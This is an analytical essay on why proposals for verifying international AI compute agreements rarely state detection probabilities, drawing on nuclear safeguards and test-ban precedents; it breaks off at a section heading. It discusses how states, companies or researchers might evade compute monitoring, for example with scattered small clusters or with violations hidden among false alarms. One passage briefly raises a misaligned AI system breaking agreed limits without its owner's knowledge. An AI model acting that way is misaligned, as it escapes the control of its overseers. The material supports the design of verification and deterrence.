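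Baker and colleagues avoided a precise definition of a violation because readers might attach too much importance to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board places political challenges outside the scope of its brief, and Cankaya leaves the content of investigations open partly because it is a political question. The board and Cankaya both defer to others on political matters, but neither mentions detection probabilities when doing so.

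The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a particularly useful test of this explanation, because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence and so has a strong interest in making verification look feasible. In a post defending the draft, a member of the MIRI team writes that "Nobody knows" how many chips would escape monitoring, then guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. That range is wide and is not a detection probability, but someone withholding numbers to help a negotiation would hardly have volunteered that the equivalent of half a million H100s might escape monitoring. The AI Futures Project also published its estimate of what China could hide, although critics could use the figure against its plan.

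The same post leaves some decisions to political leaders and negotiators. Its author imagines leaders demanding proof of compliance "to a level I find sufficient", without saying what that level would be, and lets negotiators decide whether to run a supervised AI project to estimate how far a secret one might have got. But the author attributes the uncertainty about chips to a lack of knowledge, not to deference.

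Some authors may have left figures out for undisclosed tactical reasons. But the few figures they have published include ones that would embarrass a plan's supporters, which is evidence against deliberate vagueness.

Deference to negotiators fits the evidence better, but it only explains why proposals don't say what level of doubt is acceptable. An author can leave that decision to negotiators and still describe the options. Shavit's formula lets a government choose any detection probability and calculate how many inspections it would need, and Wiesner compared several quotas for Kennedy while leaving the decision to him. Most of the AI proposals don't include even a rough comparison of this kind.

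Government secrecy explains one missing figure. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including national intelligence, and outsiders cannot know how often intelligence would uncover a hidden data centre. The agencies may have estimates that they will never publish. But researchers can openly test power meters, commercial satellite images and chip inspections, so secrecy is no reason to leave out figures for those.

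## Third explanation: no agreed threat model

Until someone specifies the violation, a detection probability is undefined, and neither better experiments nor more patient negotiators can supply one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about verification as a whole: without clear rules, there is "no way to know what counts as noncompliance".

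Writers on AI compute disagree about what a violation consists of, how large it would be and who would commit it. Changing any one of these assumptions can move the detection probability from near zero to near certainty. This would be a good reason to leave the figure out, because a single number would mislead most readers.

### Where a violation begins

The four plans for an agreement prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit, and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) set the highest. The fourth limit, 10²⁵ FLOP, is the least firm. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of a ceiling above which regulators would look more closely, but Koopmanschap, who co-wrote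 that paper, later listed it as a prohibition in a paper with Barten.

The table converts these limits into numbers of H100 chips. It assumes that a cheater wants to finish the smallest prohibited run in 90 days, and that each chip runs at half its theoretical speed and draws about a kilowatt.

| Plan | Smallest prohibited run | H100s needed | Approximate power | Regulated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
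| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | 0.26 MW | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | 2.6 MW | No level listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 260,000 | 260 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 260,000 | 260 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP |

Clymer's satellite classifier failed on sites below 10 megawatts. A 260-megawatt site is far above that limit, but 260 chips would fit in three shipping containers. The same satellites might therefore detect almost every violation of one plan and almost no violations of another, even if nobody tried to hide anything. A patient cheater would be even harder to find, because 64 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

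Some plans also limit computing speed, so a secret cluster can break the rules before it has trained anything. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* sets the maximum at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. A cluster slightly above that limit would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A detection probability calculated for a run on 260,000 chips would therefore be too high for the smallest violation of this plan.

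The levels at which regulation begins are just as far apart. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. At half speed, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach the level at which monitoring starts and four years to reach the prohibited level. Regulation begins at about 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and 1,000 in *Keep the Future Human*, the other two plans with a regulated level. If the violation is an unregistered cluster of 17 chips, hardly any method of searching from outside would find it.

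The right threshold also falls over time, because developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have covered those models.

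### What the authors fear

Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will build a superintelligence they can't control, which could lead to human extinction. They write that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They therefore set the limit below the estimated training compute of existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They also expect the parties to revise the limit during negotiations or later.

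Authors who share this fear still set different limits. The full title of *Keep the Future Human* calls for closing the gates to superintelligence, yet its limit is a thousand times higher. The authors must also disagree about how much compute is dangerous or how much restriction governments would accept.

A government that worries about falling behind a rival would measure a violation in months. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The same breach could therefore pose quite different threats depending on how much compute the violator has.

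Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about a broader set of threats, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control. Such misuse might not require any forbidden training. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. All the chips would be registered and in their declared locations, so counting them would not reveal the violation. Cankaya therefore thinks verifying only totals, such as the FLOP in a training run, is not enough, and wants a record that can identify every piece of work the chips perform.

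*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a ban on research into better AI algorithms. It cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". If the ban covers experiments that small, the probability of detecting one by searching for data centres is close to zero, however well that method detects large training runs.

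AI companies have started to discuss limits that don't refer to compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A developer could cross such a limit in a declared data centre while staying under every compute threshold in the table.

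### Who might cheat

Scher has three kinds of cheater in mind:

- a state with secret data centres and excellent security, whose project inspectors may not know exists;
- an established AI company that inspectors know about and that generally obeys the law;
- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, perhaps acting on principle.

Cankaya plans for a harsher version of the first, in which a government and all its domestic companies conspire and can use the world's best hackers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concerns a cheater who spreads chips over many small sites. Its author says the draft by Scher and colleagues "insufficiently addressed" this threat.

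The same method can work well against one of these cheaters and fail against another. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors need a utility's cooperation to monitor electricity use. They would probably get it when checking a company in a country that supports the agreement, but a government running its own secret project could order the utility to hand over false records. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address this problem, since they don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

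The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project varies even more. The figures here are invented, and they assume that each staff member decides independently whether to report. A company project with 200 staff, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, has an 87% chance of exposure. A state project with 1,000 staff has only an 18% chance if fear of the state cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.02%. A project run by five like-minded researchers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, has a 5% chance. An author who wanted to give one figure for whistleblower programmes would have to choose which of these projects it describes.

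Some cheaters might not care whether anyone detects them. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-writer of *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues that the collapse of the deal seems a bigger risk than a covert project. If a government leaves the agreement openly, the other side doesn't need inspectors to find out, and what matters is how quickly it can respond. A reader of Cankaya's draft raised the case of a misaligned AI system that breaks the rules without its owner's knowledge. Such a system might not fear punishment the way a government does.

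### The covert adversary

Cankaya narrows the problem by assuming that any party to an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret. The idea comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties that want to calculate something together without revealing their data to one another. Earlier researchers usually assumed that a dishonest party either follows the procedure but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, or may break the procedure in any way. Protecting against the second kind takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell introduce a covert adversary between these two, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught.

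Against this adversary, a procedure only has to catch any successful cheating with at least a chosen probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor. In their basic procedure, one party prepares a scrambled program for the other to run. Because the sender might secretly alter the program, it has to send two copies. The recipient opens one at random to check it and runs the other, so a sender that alters one copy has a 50% chance of getting caught. If the sender has to provide ten copies and the recipient opens nine, the chance is 90%.

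They can state these figures without knowing who will cheat or why, because they define cheating exactly. In their setting, a party cheats if it achieves something that would be impossible if a trusted outsider did the calculation for everyone. This supports the view that an undefined violation is an obstacle to giving a detection probability. It also suggests that a precise definition can sometimes make up for not knowing who the cheater is.

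Cankaya summarises the resulting rule for AI agreements. Monitoring deters cheating if

detection probability × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a party would lose 40 if caught cheating, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes. If it expects to gain 10 by cheating, the detection probability must exceed 10/40, or 25%, to deter it; if it expects to gain 30, the probability must exceed 75%. If it expects to gain 60, the threshold is 150%, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The other parties would have to make the punishment more severe or the prize less valuable. If they raised the loss to 120, for instance, any detection probability above 50% would be enough.

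The rule implicitly assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. In the 2010 journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell distinguish this from the case where a cheat who is caught gains nothing, and remark that bank robbers have less to fear if they can keep the money. If inspectors can take the gain away, the condition becomes

detection probability > gain / (gain + cost)

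| Gain from cheating (cost of getting caught: 40) | Probability to exceed if the cheater keeps the gain | Probability to exceed if the cheater loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 75% | 43% |
| 60 | No probability is enough | 60% |

A party that has finished training a model and copied it will probably keep most of the gain, but it loses much more if inspectors stop the training halfway. The required detection probability therefore depends on when inspectors would intervene and on who is cheating. Company executives who face prison have a lot to lose and might gain only a better product. A government that hopes for a lasting military advantage may think it is worth any penalty its rivals could impose. Without a threat model, analysts can't assign values to the gain and the loss, so they can't use the rule to set a detection goal.

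### False alarms and the scale of cheating

In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, readers objected that the rule works only if an alarm means that someone has cheated. Cankaya's system would use AI agents to look for forbidden uses, and the readers expected these agents to flag a lot of innocent work. A cheater could then let the agents flag its violations, keep those alarms within the usual number of false ones, and wait for the verifiers to start ignoring them. If a cheater gains 30 from cheating and loses 40 when caught, a detection probability of 90% no longer deters cheating once verifiers dismiss more than one genuine alarm in six.

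Aumann and Lindell anticipated this problem by requiring that a procedure almost never accuse an honest party, because a cheat could otherwise blame a technical fault. They argue that an honest party whose computer crashes halfway through could save its work to disk and resume, so a crash would be a poor excuse. Cankaya has no comparable guarantee. Until the parties can tell faults from violations, the deterrence rule lacks a condition that it relied on in cryptography.

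Cankaya also argues that a covert cheater is much easier to guard against than an openly hostile one, since a single slip exposes the cheater. How much this helps depends on how often the cheater has to break the rules. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of detecting each forbidden training run, a party that needs one run faces a 5% risk of detection, one that needs 10 faces about 40%, and one that needs 50 faces about 92%.

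Cankaya doesn't know which of these cases is realistic. He asks his readers what scale of covert evasion "would be consequential", and whether a party would need several secret training runs to defeat an agreement to slow AI development. He also asks how to count inference and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Ideally, he writes, evasion would be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Someone would have to determine what scale of evasion matters before turning that ideal into a detection goal.

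### Figures that depend on a chosen threat model

An author can choose a violation and give a figure for it even when others disagree about the threat model. Shavit and Baker did this when they calculated how many chips inspectors should examine. The AI Futures Project named China as the cheater and assumed that it would start hiding chips a year before the agreement. Readers who find these assumptions implausible can still see what the figures mean.

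Gan's model goes further by deriving the amount of monitoring needed from assumptions about what each country would gain and lose. In his main example, both countries have reason to keep to an agreement for 18.9 months. This rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth joining. Gan says that his inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real countries can do. His figures are therefore conditional on those inputs, but he could calculate them without anyone else agreeing with his threat model.

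In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) consider a different kind of cheater. They propose that AI companies report how much of their compute they spend on making models more capable, and they expect companies under pressure to misreport it. They concede that their basic method would not hold up against such misreporting, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect the kind of change they want, since in their example a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The 6% is a margin of error rather than a detection probability, but it is still a numerical estimate of how well a proposed system would perform against a dishonest company.

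Other authors choose a threat model but don't state a detection probability, perhaps partly because their threat models are incomplete. Scher describes three cheaters but deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would prohibit. He lists 28 ways to verify a ban and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. It would be hard to do much more without defining the offence. Cankaya describes the cheater in detail but doesn't specify how much cheating would be significant.

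Worst-case assumptions may be another reason proposals seldom state detection probabilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties to make its conclusions more robust. This is a sensible way to find out whether a system could work at all, but it is less helpful for estimating how often the system would work, because the worst possible cheater has no track record. Cankaya's cheater, for example, can build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise in secret and use only the attacks that succeed. Published tests might then be a poor guide to the attacks inspectors would face, although the cheater would still have to get past every layer of monitoring at once.

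A general dislike of rough numbers is a less convincing explanation for the missing probabilities. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the guess speculative. He could have made a similar guess about how likely each of his three cheaters was to get caught, at least for one example of forbidden research.

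This explanation fits the case of scattered chips least well. Scher and colleagues had already specified the prohibited training run and the largest cluster that anyone could keep unmonitored. MIRI then described the cheater and estimated that a change to the rules would nearly double the cost of evasion. That is a fairly complete threat model, but the post concludes only that such an operation is "highly unlikely" to stay secret, which could mean an 80% or a 99% chance of detection. By Cankaya's rule, with a cost of 40, an 80% chance would deter a cheater who expected to gain less than 32, and a 99% chance would deter one who expected to gain less than 39.6.

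## How nuclear safeguards and the test ban got their numbers

The three explanations imply different orders of work. If measurements are missing, experiments should come before detection goals. If the choice belongs to negotiators, a political agreement should come first. If the obstacle is the threat model, the first step should be to agree on what cheating would look like. Nuclear safeguards (the IAEA's inspections of civil nuclear plants) and the ban on nuclear tests both acquired numerical goals, but the order of work was nearly opposite in the two cases.

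### A promise with no numbers

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972, known to diplomats as INFCIRC/153) is the template for their agreements. It gives inspectors the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not define "timely" or "significant", but it is more exact about method. Inspectors must rely mainly on accountancy, which means comparing an operator's books with measured stocks, and must report how much material they cannot account for and how accurate that figure is.

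The negotiators seem to have left the gap on purpose. Carl Bennett, an American safeguards expert, said in December 1977 that they had kept the technical passages open because so many nations were involved. His account is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (1980), a partly declassified transcript.

The group in the title, known as SAGSI, had the job of filling the gap. The IAEA's Director General set it up in 1975 with ten members. Bennett, a member, told the NRC that Japan had made such a group one of its conditions for ratifying the treaty. He thought the Japanese government mainly wanted to assure its public that Japan would be treated the same as everyone else. Numbers help with this because an inspectorate that applies the same quantity everywhere cannot easily be stricter with one country.

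SAGSI's members served as individuals, though with their governments' consent, and kept diplomats out of their meetings. The IAEA's staff wanted them to start by quantifying the goals, but the members insisted on dealing first with how the agency should report its results. Many of them felt that nothing would improve until the agency had to account for its performance.

In 1977 SAGSI recommended values for four quantities: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. According to the physicist Thomas Cochran's 2005 paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that inspectors still use the provisional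 quantities.

### From an assumed bomb to a set of goals

The IAEA (1983) explained the values in a booklet for general readers.

| Term | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Material needed for one bomb, including losses in manufacture |
| Detection time | Roughly the time needed to make bomb parts: 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 months from spent fuel, about a year from natural or low-enriched uranium | Assumed preparations by the cheating state |
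| Detection probability | 90% to 95% | Judgement about what would deter a state and reassure others |
| False alarm probability | Below 5% | Judgement, used in planning samples |

The quantities and times are based on a particular threat model, in which a state wants its first nuclear weapon and takes the material from a plant it has declared. The amounts needed for one bomb come from an estimate the United Nations published in 1967. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the times apply to a state that has already built the facilities it needs to process the material, rehearsed with dummy components, and assembled and tested every other part of the weapon. They therefore cover only the last stage of building the weapon. A state that had prepared less would need more time, and inspectors would have a better chance of catching it before it finished.

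The IAEA then relaxed its detection times for practical reasons. A full inventory at a plant that handles plutonium powder or liquid often takes more than seven to ten days, and the operator has to stop production for it, so requiring one every ten days would close the plant. The IAEA therefore asked only that detection times be of the same "order of magnitude" as the time needed to make bomb parts, and defined "order of magnitude" as a factor of one to three. By 1983 inspectors were aiming for two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and by 2001 the goal was a month.

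The IAEA also decided not to plan for some kinds of cheating. A state could, for example, take less than a significant quantity of nuclear material from each of many plants and combine it. The agency considered this unattractive because it needs so many accomplices, and added that guarding against it would require a politically unacceptable amount of inspection. The threat model therefore depended partly on what governments would accept, and not only on how likely each scheme was.

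No comparable reasoning lies behind the 90% to 95%. The IAEA wrote that the goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that the choice involved policy. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a declassified memo to the NRC commissioners, describes an October 1977 State Department cable. The cable proposed the same 8 kg and 25 kg, a detection probability of 95% to 99% for those materials and 90% for low-enriched uranium, and false alarm rates of 1% to 5%. Nobody had done a formal study to arrive at these figures, or rigorously tried to check that they were consistent with one another.

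The cable arrived too late for SAGSI's September meeting, so the group's values cannot have come from it, and SAGSI may have reasoned more carefully. Still, the 90% figure that Baker carried over from nuclear inspections to AI chips has a weaker basis than its long use suggests.

The memo also records an argument about whether a goal must be achievable. The State Department argued in its cable that goals should not shrink to fit what inspectors could currently do, because the shortfall would show where money and research were needed. The NRC's staff replied that a goal should be reachable by some foreseeable means within a reasonable time, because an impractical one could discredit the idea of setting goals. They also worried that governments might take any stated quantity as permission to lose slightly less than that amount.

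### How skilled is the cheater?

In his best-known objection, Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He estimates that a highly skilled designer could make a one-kiloton weapon (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) from 1 kg of plutonium, while a designer with little skill would need about 3 kg for that yield, or 6 kg for 20 kilotons.

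The IAEA had addressed this point in 1983, saying that its amounts include unavoidable losses in manufacture and that only states already possessing nuclear weapons had the sophisticated techniques to use much less. If so, 8 kg is not far from Cochran's 6 kg for an unskilled designer who wants a 20-kiloton weapon. The two sides disagree more about who the cheater is than about physics. According to Moore, different assumptions about the adversary also explain why the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8.

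The choice affects how much work inspectors have to do. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in a store, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a cheater would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. For illustration, take a store of 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each:

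| Significant quantity | Containers to empty | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 4 | 219 | 80 | 28 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 342 | 147 | 53 |
| 1 kg | 1 | 450 | 250 | 100 |

Under Cochran's figure, inspectors would have to check nine out of ten containers. They would also have to visit more often, because a plant takes less time to produce a smaller quantity. Moore estimates that halving the amount set for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, and thinks this is why any change is so politically charged for an agency that is always short of money. The values may have lasted partly because revising them would be expensive.

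Cochran accepts the estimate that turning metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days. In 1945, American scientists made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran is puzzled that the detection goal is as long as a month. The factor of three explains the arithmetic, but a well-prepared state could then finish its components weeks before the inspectors' deadline. He also argues that even a month is far too short for diplomacy, and that the IAEA's staff could not finish their report to the agency's governing board in that time. The detection goals are based on how long a cheater needs, whereas Gan's response window for AI is based on what the other side can still do.

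### Goals and results

For some years the IAEA published how often it met its goals. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), by a former head of the agency's inspections, gives the results for 2000. The agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, and partly met it at another 7%. It fully met its timeliness goal at 85% of them and partly met it at another 7%. Results were worse at some of the most sensitive plants. The agency fully met the quantity goal at three of the four reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, and at six of the nine enrichment plants.

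An attainment rate of 88% means that inspectors completed all the prescribed checks at 88% of the facilities. It is not the probability that those checks would have caught a determined cheat. Heinonen points out that a missed goal is not evidence of cheating either. Attainment also depends on budgets. In 1979 the IAEA carried out only 39% of the inspection work it had agreed with governments, and in 1981 about 54%.

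The IAEA offered a different kind of evidence that its checks worked. Its inspectors found numerous anomalies every year, mostly printing errors, measurement errors and faulty instruments, and resolved all of them. The agency took the number of small errors found as an indication of what it could detect. That is reasonable up to a point, but finding printing errors that nobody tried to hide is weaker evidence that inspectors would find something a state was trying to conceal.

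At large reprocessing plants, measurement error can hide the loss of many significant quantities of plutonium. Inspectors compare the plutonium that enters with the plutonium that leaves or remains, and each measurement is slightly uncertain. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with an uncertainty of 1%. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, at a false alarm rate of 5%, 246 kg of plutonium would have to be missing, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

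The figure follows from ordinary statistics if plutonium makes up about 0.93% of the fuel:

1. The plant handles about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, so an uncertainty of 1% is about 75 kg.
2. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645 times the uncertainty, or 123 kg.
3. Measurement error can also make a real loss look smaller than it is. For a 95% chance of exceeding the alarm level, the true loss must be another 123 kg higher, which gives 246 kg.

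The same steps give the probability of detecting that one bomb's worth of nuclear material is missing, assuming one full accounting of the material a year and no other monitoring.

| Spent fuel processed per year | Uncertainty in plutonium | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 0.9 kg | 3 kg | Nearly 100% |
| 100 tonnes | 9 kg | 31 kg | About 20% |
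| 800 tonnes | 75 kg | 246 kg | About 6% |

At the largest plant, inspectors would raise an alarm 5% of the time if nothing were missing and 6% of the time if a bomb's worth were missing, so an alarm would be almost worthless as evidence. In 1978 the NRC's staff already doubted that the plutonium goal was achievable in any country with a reprocessing plant of 100 tonnes a year or more. OTA, which advised the US Congress on technology, later used about the same plant size as the limit of what accountancy could assure.

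Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for weakening its goal to match what its instruments could do. The agency had defended this approach in 1983, arguing that it would be unreasonable to demand the technically impossible. It had raised the quantity it aimed to detect to as much as five significant quantities at a few plants, but those handled low-enriched uranium. A state that diverted such material would still have to enrich it further or put it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to notice. The argument is much weaker for separated plutonium, which needs neither step.

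The IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and more frequent partial inventories. OTA agreed that judging the system by accountancy alone understates its effectiveness, but found the contribution of the other measures very difficult to quantify. The IAEA had similarly said that it could set a detection probability for accountancy but had no method for calculating one for a whole plant. The 90% to 95% figure therefore covered only accountancy, even at the sites that inspectors visited.

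### Plants that nobody declared

The goals were even less useful against a plant built in secret. Under INFCIRC/153, states had to report all their peaceful nuclear material, but inspectors had no right to search for sites a state had not reported. The IAEA wrote that no state would allow foreign inspectors to roam its territory. It thought national intelligence services would "probably" detect any significant undeclared plant, but gave no probability.

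The same booklet described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a massive secret weapons programme, partly close to the sites that inspectors were visiting. OTA concluded that making sure states had no undeclared plants was probably more important than further improving inspections at declared ones. For fourteen years, the numerical goals had concentrated on the less important part of the problem, but it would be unfair to blame the goals for that, because governments had withheld the authority to search.

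The IAEA has since obtained wider access in many countries, and has moved from treating similar plants alike to planning for each state as a whole. Under this State-level approach, analysts list plausible sequences of steps a state could take to obtain material for a bomb. In one example from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared site. The analysts don't try to judge whether the state intends to take any of these steps.

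Safeguards still use numerical goals, but planners can vary them. A goal may be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. For sampling, the common detection probabilities are 20%, 50% and 90%. The IAEA warns that the probability achieved may be lower, since inspectors can overlook a defect. This method can be used to calculate the chance of detecting cheating on the declared steps of a path, but not the conversion of plutonium at an undeclared site, because there is no register to sample from.

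The IAEA uses expert judgement to assess whether a state has secret nuclear activities. In *SAGSI*, Carlson, who chaired the advisory group of that name from 2001 to 2006, argues that a conclusion that something is absent can never be as definitive as a measurement of a declared stock. Instead of offering a detection probability, he suggests that states will trust such conclusions only if they understand how the agency looks for signs of secret activity and can see that it does so in a disciplined way.

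When the IAEA has concluded that a state has no secret plants, it may inspect the declared ones less. It then lowers a numerical standard for declared plants on the basis of a judgement it hasn't quantified. This makes sense only if the agency is very likely to find secret plants and the state can't send diverted material abroad for processing. Kuperman and colleagues question both assumptions.

The IAEA has also published less about its results over time. By 2010, Heinonen reports, it no longer separated the quantity and timeliness results, and its report for 2015 contained no attainment figures. The agency still set minimum goals for facilities and states, but outsiders could not see whether inspectors had met them.

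### Seismology first, treaty later

For the test ban, governments organized technical work on detection before they had a treaty to verify. Underground tests remained legal after the 1963 quarrel over inspections, and it was still unclear how well anyone could detect them. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how countries could share seismic data, and then to try it.

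The group ran three large trials. In 1984 the participating stations exchanged summary measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings as well. The third trial began in 1995 with continuous data from a network meant to be permanent. By then, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The talks started in 1994, 18 years after the group's first meeting, and ended in 1996.

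The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and contains no detection probability. It does list 16 laboratories and 321 monitoring stations, which detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity. The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if nobody tried to muffle it. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about 15 times as powerful. Diplomats could therefore agree on an absolute ban and on the equipment without stating in the treaty that the equipment might miss a small test.

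The network seems to have exceeded its target. Seismologists usually describe a network's sensitivity by the smallest event it would detect with 90% probability. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that, by this standard, the seismic stations could detect unmuffled explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world. The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 stations detected the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, even though the network was unfinished.

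Six detections out of six would be weak evidence on their own, because they do not rule out a miss rate of almost four in ten. Also, no seismic station is known to have recorded two very small tests that India announced on 13 May 1998. Either they were too small to detect or India overstated them. Confidence in the network comes mainly from earthquakes, which produce thousands of signals a year, of every strength and in many places, so seismologists can measure the network's sensitivity without waiting for a treaty violation.

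Muffling remains the weak point of seismic monitoring. Under the conditions most favorable to a cheater, cavity decoupling (setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity) can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so that one kiloton looks like 14 tonnes. The one-kiloton target excluded explosions muffled in this way.

Under the test ban, governments make a political decision about which alarms to act on. The network's data centre lists tens of thousands of events a year, and governments judge which are suspicious. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, who have no agreed false alarm rate to determine how they should vote.

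The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 despite good measurements, and doubts about verification were among the objections. The treaty has never come into force.

### Which explanation the precedents support

The safeguards case suggests that target values can be set before detection is measured. SAGSI proposed its values while experts at a major regulator doubted that inspectors could meet some of them, and the IAEA adopted them anyway.

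The case partly supports the idea that negotiators should decide how much doubt is acceptable. The political commitment came first, and states accepted undefined terms for several years afterwards. But diplomats left the numbers to technical experts, whereas under this explanation AI researchers leave them to diplomats. Nobody will supply a figure if each group waits for the other.

The safeguards case fits the third explanation better. By 1972 governments had agreed on who the cheater would be (a state without nuclear weapons), what it would divert and from where. "Significant" could then mean enough material for one bomb, and the experts could look up that amount. There was no such agreement for undeclared plants, and no number followed. But the lack of access to those plants would explain the missing number just as well.

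The test ban is the best precedent for measuring before there is a treaty. For much of its existence, the Group of Scientific Experts had no treaty text and little prospect of one, yet it produced work that governments could later adopt. The 2026 experiments on power meters resemble the group's early work, but rival governments did not run them together, so either side could more easily dismiss the results.

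Seismologists could start work with only a rough threat model because an explosion has a yield, a place and a time, regardless of who sets it off or why. In both precedents, people could describe the violation before anyone set a numerical target for detecting it. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that having a defined violation matters more than whether the treaty or the testing comes first.

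The number is harder to find for AI than for nuclear safeguards or the test ban. Physics roughly determines how much plutonium a bomb requires, and 8 kg has been the working figure since 1977. The dangerous amount of computation is unknown and keeps falling, so a "significant quantity" of compute chosen in 2023 might already be too large.

Another difference is that inspectors with accurate enough scales can detect that plutonium has left a plant, but they cannot determine what chips are computing by counting them.

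Seismologists could also practise on earthquakes. Satellite analysts can practise on ordinary data centres, but these resemble a hidden data centre less closely than an earthquake's signal resembles a bomb's. Nuclear safeguards also had an institution, the IAEA, that could adopt a rough value provisionally, use it to plan the next year's inspections and revise it if governments objected. AI researchers who publish a figure today have no inspectorate to use and revise it.

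## Whether proposals should state a number now

A published detection probability would be useful even before an inspectorate exists to adopt it. Governments could use it to estimate the cost of monitoring, and critics could dispute it. The main argument against publishing one now is that cheats, opponents and careless readers might misuse it.

### What a figure is good for

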